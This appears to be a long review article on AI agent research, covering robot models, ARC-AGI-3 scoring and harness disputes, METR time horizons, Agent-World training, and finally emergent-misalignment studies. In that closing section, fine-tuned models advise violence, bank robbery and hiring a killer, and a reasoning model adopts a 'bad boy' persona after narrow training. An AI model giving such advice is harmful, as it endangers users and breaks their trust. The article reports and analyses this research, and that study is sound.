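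The main disagreement is over how models should learn to control robots. Generalist AI expects them to learn from physical data, which few others have collected on the same scale. Skild AI, which makes a competing in-context robot model called S1, likewise argues that the main purpose of pretraining in robotics is to make in-context learning possible. Alternatively, general models may acquire enough control as they improve. Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts at tasks that require precision, compared with 17% for the top-ranked robot model. But it averaged 22.5% over all RoboDojo tasks, up from 0.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 with the same tools. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training, so they don't know how much of that improvement came from robot data.

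General models can also be too slow to control a robot directly. When Anthropic tested language models that controlled simulated machines directly, it paused the simulation while each model computed its next action, because many would otherwise have failed by reacting too slowly. A robot's physical surroundings can't be paused. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest leaving reasoning and replanning to the general model and fast movements to a specialised one. The agent that Bao and colleagues used already divides the work this way. In simulation, its vision-language-action model succeeded 50% of the time by itself and 92.6% when Astra directed it, and access to demonstration clips raised this to 96.5%.

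## ARC-AGI-3: agents in games they have never seen

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. Unlike the models in the robot experiments, the agent gets no written instruction or demonstration explaining the task. The original prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise explains only how to submit a move. The agent has to play to find out what the objects do and how to win.

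In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nothing changes between moves, so a slow model is at no disadvantage, unlike in the commercial games that SIMA 2 plays. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols and avoided resemblance to existing games. Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can block each other.

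Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine rules learned earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols, so a player has to learn about navigation, combat and how the patrols move. Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its own competition.

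### Scoring an agent against people

An agent could eventually stumble on a solution by trying everything. The winner of a preview contest in 2025 scored 12.58% with a small network that predicted which moves would change the screen, and it relied largely on search. ARC Prize therefore scores each completed level by the number of actions the agent used:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

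Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline for that level. The paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, but its printed formula would allow 132% because it applies the limit before squaring. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more.

Suppose an agent plays a six-level game. It matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes 40 actions on the fourth where the baseline is 20, and never finishes the fifth. The fourth level scores (20/40)² = 0.25, and the whole game scores

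(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 7/21, or 33%

The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/21, or 48%, in this example. ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times the baseline on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4%.

ARC Prize set the baseline by testing members of the public in San Francisco, usually ten or more per game. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline h was originally the action count of the second-best player on each level. That made the score too sensitive to luck, so ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

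ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In its records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Only two of 14 players completed bp35. Each level's baseline excludes people who got stuck on it, so a score of 100% is well above the average tester's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

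Forum user momom2 described the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking", because the method guarantees a high human score. This is a fair objection to treating 100% as typical human performance, but it doesn't explain why AI models' scores rose so much under the same rule.

### Six months of scores

The table lists verified scores on the semi-private games, all with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

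| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March release, as rescored) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

Newer models did not always score higher. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both lower than Opus 4.6's score.

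For Opus 4.8, ARC Prize changed the prompt to encourage models to carry useful information forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt can't account for much of the rise, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with it.

The models were also tested at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model generates before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was only time to test that model at "high", whereas Astra's 62.7% came at "max". At "high", Astra scored 54.8%, still far above Opus 5, although the two companies' settings may not be equivalent. ARC Prize reports a single run, not an average of several, so small differences between scores mean little.

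### Why the same model scored 99.9%

ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day as the 62.7%. This score was 99.9%, with a different harness called the Provider Adapter. The weights and the games were the same, but the model kept different information between moves.

The Standard harness keeps the notes a model writes in its visible replies but discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI examined this set-up in July and found that it also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history can hold about 42 screens, or fewer if it includes notes. People need about 50 actions for one level of the game vc33, so a model could lose its record of the start of a level before reaching the end.

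The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the history becomes too long, the adapter compacts it into a shorter version, as Codex does. It does not supply the games' rules or a strategy for playing them.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
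| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The best Standard run cost about $26,000, and the best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000. In games solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens overall, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again at every move.

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model writes more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness preserves.

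TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no private reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also corrects a popular comparison, which TNW had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models.

But TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. OpenAI had already tried two memory features, retained reasoning and compaction, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, and they raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Even with these features, the older model scored lower than Astra did without them. At maximum effort, they added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added about 49 points without the features and 60 with them. The comparison is approximate because Sol played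 the public games and Astra the semi-private ones. It suggests that the model and harness reinforce each other, in which case the 99.9% can't be divided into fixed shares for each.

### When the harness contains the answers

The Provider Adapter is a general memory system, but a harness can also contain knowledge of the games. ARC Prize built a harness with as much human knowledge as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games. That score is almost no evidence of the model's own ability. A version of the general-purpose agent harness OpenClaw, with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%.

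Software company Agno reports that, in its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 95% and 100% on the public games in a harness that saves manuals for later use. When Gemini 3.7 Flash started with material from GPT-5.6, it scored 89% in one run and 96% in another. These results show how one agent can pass knowledge to another as text, without sharing a model.

Harnesses help much more in some games than in others. The ARC Prize paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On bp35 it scored 0% with and without the harness. The researchers had designed their harnesses for three other games, so some of the benefit carried over to tr87, although the paper concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

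ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which set-up is fairest. ARC Prize originally published only Standard scores, because they compare all models under the same conditions and, in its view, a future general intelligence should not need special help. OpenAI replied that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so removing it makes them look less capable than they are in use. There was also a dispute over whether the July comparison treated the models equally. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize may have tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

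ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately, which is sensible. Standard scores are better for judging the effect of a change in weights. For a company choosing an agent, the score with the memory features it will actually use matters more. The distinction may not last, because ARC Prize expects in its paper that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will become part of the models' own services. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which was first applied to GPT-3 from outside and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

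Researchers are still trying new harnesses. *VISTA* (2026) tests an image-based harness with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, so later models have almost no room to improve there.

### General ability or practice on similar games

The rise may have occurred because the models became better at adapting to anything new, because their developers trained them on similar games, or because the models became better at keeping track of what they had learned.

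ARC Prize mainly supports the first. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's view that Opus 5 led because of stronger logical reasoning, and reports that the model translated the games into algebraic notation. Astra developed an even more compact notation. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a plan for three successive changes to two mechanisms. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra played the game tu93 by writing separate programs for the maze, combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

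Astra's action counts are stronger evidence. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. An agent that acted at random would need many more. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually needs about as many actions as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could do so efficiently.

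These results show that Astra learned the rules of individual games quickly, but not where it acquired that ability. AdA could also explore unfamiliar worlds, but only ones like those it had trained in. Developers now train language-model agents across many synthetic environments as well. The Decoder says it is plausible that targeted data and reinforcement learning contributed to Opus 5's jump.

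ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, in which models had to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent thousands of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize found a clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test, but Gemini referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the test's colours for those numbers.

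Private games protect well against memorised solutions, because a developer cannot train on the answer to a game it has never seen. The protection is weaker for the semi-private set, because ARC Prize has to send those games to the companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time.

Keeping games private does not stop developers from training models on imitations. Developers know the grid, the controls and the general style from the public set, and outsiders cannot inspect their training data. ARC Prize checks for novelty by testing whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This helps keep the games distinct from one another, but it can't detect whether a model has trained on thousands of similar ones.

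ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private games have leaked. But its paper says the semi-private games are much harder, while its testing policy says the public ones are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper. Until ARC Prize resolves this contradiction, changes in the gap will be hard to interpret.

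A more useful test would keep the games' logic but change their appearance. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text to find out how much of the difficulty comes from visual and spatial reasoning. The match was inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. If a model did well on the grids but poorly on new games presented as text, practice on grids would become a more likely explanation for its success.

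The memory features of the Provider Adapter cannot explain the rise in the Standard column, because the Standard harness gave Opus 5 and Astra no access to their past private reasoning. But the models may have become better at choosing what to write down. That skill is in the weights, and training on any long task could improve it.

The rise in scores probably comes from better models rather than memorised answers, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to problems unlike these games. The harness mainly preserves the model's own reasoning, so it is a poor fit for the criticism that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. ARC Prize raises a better objection, that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It therefore does not claim that Astra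 has reached artificial general intelligence.

### A second measure: METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures progress on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs.

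To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. These agents also need a harness, so a time horizon measures the model and its software together, as an ARC-AGI-3 score does.

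Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 despite its 12-hour horizon on software tasks. It could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, but it could barely play games that most people who solve them finish within 20 minutes. The ARC Prize paper's explanation is that current models reason best in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where software can check their answers. Programming meets both conditions. The memory limits of the Standard harness probably also contributed to the low score. A longer horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can adapt to an unfamiliar environment.

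In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks around that length, and enough failures among them, to estimate it. When a model completes most of the longest tasks available, a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. METR will need longer tasks to measure how far later models exceed 16 hours.

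## Agent-World: training one model across many synthetic environments

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but outsiders cannot see how much practice in similar environments OpenAI gave it. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes this kind of training in detail for much smaller models. The researchers built 1,978 software environments with 19,822 tools and trained two open Qwen3 models in them, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. Each environment is a set of files, such as a shop's customer and order records, together with tools that read or change them. The researchers hope that a model trained in enough of these environments will also be able to use tools it has never seen.

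### An online shop, from theme to reward

The researchers started each environment with a theme taken from a public catalogue of tool servers, the documentation of existing tools or companies' product requirement documents. For each theme, an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, searched the web for suitable data, saved it as files and went back several times to add more. A coding agent then wrote the tools as Python functions, with tests for each. A tool stayed in the environment if it ran and passed more than half of its tests, so some tools may contain errors.

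The system creates many of its tasks by working backwards from a solution. A language model first gives the link between each pair of tools a weight of 3 if one tool needs the other's output, 2 if the output is useful but also available elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. In a shop, the tool that displays an order needs an order number from the customer's account, so that link should get a 3. A random walk then picks a sequence of tools, favouring links with higher weights. If the probabilities were proportional to the weights, a walk choosing among links weighted 3, 2 and 1 would take them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

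The system runs the chosen sequence, saves the result as the reference answer, and has a language model write a request that leads to this answer but doesn't name any tools. For tasks with loops and conditions, a model instead writes one program as the solution and another to check answers. An agent attempts each task five times, and the system discards the task unless at least two attempts succeed.

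One published example is a shop with 17 tools, where a customer called Anya Sanchez wants to return several products. The agent finds her account from her name and postcode and looks through four orders, one of which has arrived and qualifies for a return. It asks which items she wants to return and where the refund should go, then submits the return. The task has four criteria: the items belong to a delivered order, the refund goes where she confirmed, the order's status changes to "return requested", and the returned items are exactly the ones she chose. For tasks of this kind, a language model judges each criterion, and the reward is 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise, so an agent that returns one wrong item scores the same as one that does nothing.

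### Learning from eight attempts at a time

Dong and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 recorded attempts by a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8, a stronger ByteDance model. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. Each gradient step covers 32 tasks, and the model attempts each one eight times. The training method, GRPO, compares every attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

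advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts at Anya's return succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The gradient step makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that others succeed, as they did for AdA.

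The model's failures also determine what it practises next. After a round of training, the system picks five environments from each of 20 categories and creates new tasks in them. A diagnostic agent reads the logs of failed attempts, ranks the environments where the model is weakest and writes guidelines for new training tasks, which might target mistakes in updating records. The model trains on those tasks and the cycle repeats.

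Two such rounds raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a set of database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%. The original Qwen3-14B scored 9.5%, so most of the improvement came before the model's failures influenced its training tasks. The same procedure improved a model from a rival project. But Dong and colleagues compare each round only with the previous one, not with an equal amount of extra training on random tasks, which might have helped as much.

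### Results outside the training environments

The main tests used three outside benchmarks. MCP-Mark covers services such as GitHub, Notion and the database system Postgres. BFCL V4 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, including for web search and memory. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for a shop, a telecoms company and an airline. The table includes two rival methods, EnvScaler and AWM, which also generate environments as programs.

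| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 2.4% | 40.4% | 26.2% |
| EnvScaler-8B | 5.6% | 47.6% | 37.9% |
| Agent-World-8B | 8.9% | 51.4% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 3.4% | 41.0% | 32.4% |
| AWM-14B | 5.1% | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Agent-World-14B | 13.3% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

The τ²-Bench column averages the three categories equally. Dong and colleagues report higher averages for their own models, 61.8% and 65.4%, which match the averages of the shop and telecoms scores without the airline category, where their models do worst. With that category included, the 8-billion-parameter model scores below Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters and scores 58.5%, although the paper reports that the smaller model does better. All four proprietary models in the paper's results table have higher averages than both Agent-World models on all three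 benchmarks, contrary to the abstract's claim that the Agent-World models consistently outperform strong proprietary models. On MCP-Mark, the proprietary models score between 33.3% and 54.7%.

The improvement over the original Qwen3 models is still large. How much of it reflects transfer depends on how much the benchmarks differ from the training environments, and Dong and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. The tools that handle Anya's return have the same names as tools in τ²-Bench's public code for its shop category, for example "return_delivered_order_items". The two shops may well have a common source, which would make the 8-billion-parameter model's 72.8% in that category poor evidence of transfer. Its gains in telecoms (from 18.0% to 50.9%) and on the airline tasks (from 26.5% to 40.0%) are more convincing.

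Earlier methods improved some abilities and left others weak. Simulator-8B, which trained in environments simulated by a language model, did better than Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench but scored only 23.9% on BFCL V4. EnvScaler-8B raised all three averages, but it solved no Notion tasks and did worse than Qwen3-8B on two sets of programming tasks.

Agent-World is the more consistent method, as Dong and colleagues claim, but its gains are also uneven. About three quarters of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement on MCP-Mark comes from file and Postgres tasks. That model scored only 4.4% on GitHub, 3.6% on Notion and 4.0% on browser tasks. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better on any of the three, while AWM-14B reached 8.7% on GitHub.

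The model does not seem to have lost its other skills in training. The 8-billion-parameter Agent-World model kept its ability in mathematics, whereas SIMA 2 lost some of Gemini's mathematical ability. On Claw-Eval, a test of assistant tasks, the Agent-World model scored 30.5%, up from 25.6% for the original model.

### More environments or more tasks?

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 and tested the models in four benchmark categories. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with marked jumps from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, and smaller gains after that. Web search rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the increase in the average. The starting score of 18.4% equals the original Qwen3-8B's average in these categories, so the full rise seems to include the effect of any training at all as well as the effect of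 more environments.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper published a month later, argues that adding more tasks within one set of rules cannot replace adding more sets of rules, which would predict this curve. It defines an environment by its rules: the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a test of success. For example, adding a thousand customers with returns to a shop creates new tasks, but requiring a manager's code for refunds creates a new environment. Rewriting a tool's internal code changes the environment only if the agent could notice a difference by using the tool.

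To measure how much an agent depends on its home environment E₀, Zhang and colleagues use

gap = average over environments E of |V(E) − V(E₀)|

where V is the agent's average score on the tasks of an environment. Suppose it scores 60% at home and 80% and 40% in two other environments. Its average away from home is also 60%, which hides the problem, but the gap is 20 points.

The formula shows that doing well in one environment and doing well in many are different goals, but not that practice in one fails to help in the others. Showing that would take experiments, and Zhang and colleagues report none. They also accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work with the same stable tools.

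Agent-World's data is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' argument but doesn't test it. They classify Agent-World as increasing recorded attempts, tasks and environments together, and its paper doesn't report whether the number of tasks stayed the same as the number of environments grew. The figure of 1,978 environments probably also overstates how many different sets of rules the models met. In the published email, calendar and food-delivery environments, nearly every tool lists, looks up or searches records, and none changes anything. An agent familiar with the calendar would find little new in the food-delivery service. This similarity could be one reason the gains shrank after 500 environments.

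A direct test would train two models on 5,000 tasks each, one using ten environments with 500 tasks apiece and the other using 1,000 environments with five apiece. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the second model should do better with unfamiliar tools. The researchers would have to check that the rules of the 1,000 environments really differ.

### Imitation and reward when the rules change

Agent-World uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning (RL), so its scores can't show which of them helps a model deal with changed rules. Chu and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one test, a model had to follow walking directions. It was trained to answer with compass directions, then tested under a new rule that required turns such as left and right. SFT improved results under the old rule but made them worse under the new one.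 RL improved results under the new rule and also transferred better when the researchers changed the images.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the supervised model as having collapsed into a lookup table from phrases to compass directions, losing spatial reasoning it had before training. It attributes the difference to the source of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward text that someone else wrote, even if the model was very unlikely to produce it. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so each update mostly shifts probability among things it could already do.

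The title of the study by Chu and colleagues is broader than their results. They found that reinforcement learning still needed supervised fine-tuning first, to make the model's output format stable. Their supervised training also did little to make the models use the rule. If every training example uses compass directions, a model that ignores the sentence stating the rule makes no more errors than one that uses it. Examples with varied rules would remove this shortcut, and imitation might then transfer much better. REGENT learned only by imitation, and it adapted to new games because its training examples came with demonstrations it had to use. Still, reinforcement learning did better with the same unvarying rule, so the training method seems to matter as well as the data.

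### Why a small LoRA addition can be enough

*LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) argues that in reinforcement learning, training a small LoRA addition can work as well as training all of a model's weights, because the reward for each episode, or complete attempt, carries so little information.

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. With Agent-World's eight attempts at each of 5,000 tasks, one pass through the data supplies at most 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A rank-16 addition to a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 131,072 adjustable numbers. Even if each number could store only one bit, the addition could hold about three times as much information as the rewards, and a model has hundreds of such matrices.

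Supervised fine-tuning supplies far more information because the model can learn from every token of an example. If each of the 40,000 recorded attempts contained 2,000 tokens from the stronger model, and each token supplied one bit, the total would be 80 million bits. A small addition to the model could lack the capacity to store that much.

The argument covers only the information in the rewards. The attempts also contain tool results, and the model may learn some of the patterns in them during training. Even with enough capacity, a low-rank change may not be able to express the behaviour a task requires. But if the argument holds for long agent tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning for different jobs could still share a model.

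### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks training in synthetic environments is the wrong approach. According to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), he left the company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learns in advance is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting from its own experience.

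One limit of Agent-World is that its models learn from their failures only during training. If a real shop later changes its refund policy, the model's weights stay the same unless a developer trains it again.

Agent-World's models learn from rewards, although other people's software defines those rewards, so another of Sutton's criticisms applies less well to them. Jin's *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (2026) reports Sutton's view that language models cannot judge their own behaviour because they have no goals or rewards, which describes next-word prediction.

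Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the case for continuing with current training methods. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If the context window becomes long enough to hold months of work, the model's weights may not need to change on the job. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough. One is that practice requires environments that thousands of agents can use at once. Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, and building copies of websites takes a lot of labour. Agent-World automates this work for files and tools, which are simpler to copy than websites.

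A stronger reply to Sutton is that pretraining makes learning from experience practical. A network with random weights would almost never complete Anya's return by chance. All eight attempts would fail, so every advantage would be zero and the network would learn nothing. The 40,000 bits of reward are useful only because Qwen3 can already read a request and call a tool. The fine-tuned copies of GEN-1.5 likewise needed only five minutes of data and ten gradient steps per task. Harvey (2026), in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, points out that these brief weight updates are closer to Sutton's idea than in-context learning is.

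Sutton rejects this reply. He says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* that prior knowledge must be a basis for actual knowledge, and that a language model has no standard for what makes an action good. This is hard to reconcile with Agent-World, where pretrained knowledge evidently helped the models earn rewards. His argument is stronger on lasting skill, although continual learning risks catastrophic forgetting. Sequoia Capital quotes his claim that such forgetting is "totally curable". But according to Hu's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (2026), he admits that OaK, his own design for a continually learning agent, cannot be built yet.

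With continual learning, two agents that started from the same weights but worked in different workplaces would gradually become different models. They might then make fewer of the same mistakes, but a safety test of the original weights would become less and less informative about either of them.

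## Fine-tuning experiments in which a narrow change spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can quickly make two agents that start from the same weights behave differently. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, and it began to recommend violence in conversations unrelated to programming. They used the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour that appears across many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. A few months later, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another model's preferences by training on lists of numbers that the other model produced.

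### Insecure code and violent advice

Each of Betley and colleagues' training examples pairs a request for Python code with an answer that contains a security flaw the user didn't ask for and the answer doesn't mention. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in over 80% of cases, as the examples had taught it to do, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. Unexpectedly, it also gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects. El País's *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reports such answers in 20% of cases, compared with 0% for the original model, and a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned model suggested expired medicine to a bored user and a hired killer to a woman who was fed up with her husband.

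These percentages come from a short list of open-ended questions that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They do not measure how often the model would harm users in ordinary conversations.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In one, the same requests received secure code. In the other, users asked for the original insecure programs for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The insecure code can't be the whole cause, because the teaching dataset contained the same code. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that an assistant can give flawed code to a teacher who wants it without bad intentions, whereas slipping it to an unsuspecting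 user suggests malice.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients that the insecure and teaching datasets produce in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were identical. This is good evidence that the wording of the request changes what a model learns from an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model learns opposite things from the two datasets, because Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing. If that average covers both datasets, subtracting it would make the two groups' average gradients point in opposite directions even if they originally differed only slightly.

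### A villain learned in pretraining

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the right answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

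Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters. The idea resembles the Bayesian account of GPT-3's prompts, with characters in place of tasks:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a helpful character starts with a 99% share and a malicious one with 1%, and the malicious one is 50 times as likely to hide a flaw in the code. Raising the malicious share to 50% makes flawed code about 17 times as probable, so training can reduce its errors by raising that share. But the malicious character then also answers questions about marriage and boredom. In the teaching dataset, a helpful character would also supply the flawed code, so changing the shares would do little to reduce errors.

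To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable parts. At a given layer, each token produces a long list of numbers h. The autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of fixed directions v:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each f gives the strength of one direction, and almost every f is zero for any one token. The autoencoder had 2.1 million directions. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then tested each one by adding multiples of it to h while the model generated text.

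The direction with the strongest effect was most active on pretraining texts that quoted morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced them. Its activity also increased more in every misaligned version they compared than in any aligned one. Adding and subtracting the direction provides stronger evidence than a correlation would, but outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights.

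Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because rewards carry little information, the researchers take the misalignment as a sign that the broad misbehaviour was already easy to reach from the pretrained weights.

Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning wears away the safety training, so the model falls back toward its earlier behaviour. He gave three versions of Qwen the sentence opening "I wish I could". The safety-trained version strongly favoured words like "help". For both the version without safety training and the one fine-tuned on insecure code, the likely next words included ones like "control" and "erase". However, Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a GPT-4o version that had never been trained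 to refuse harmful requests. Lost safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though that version had still been trained to be helpful and may have lost some of that training.

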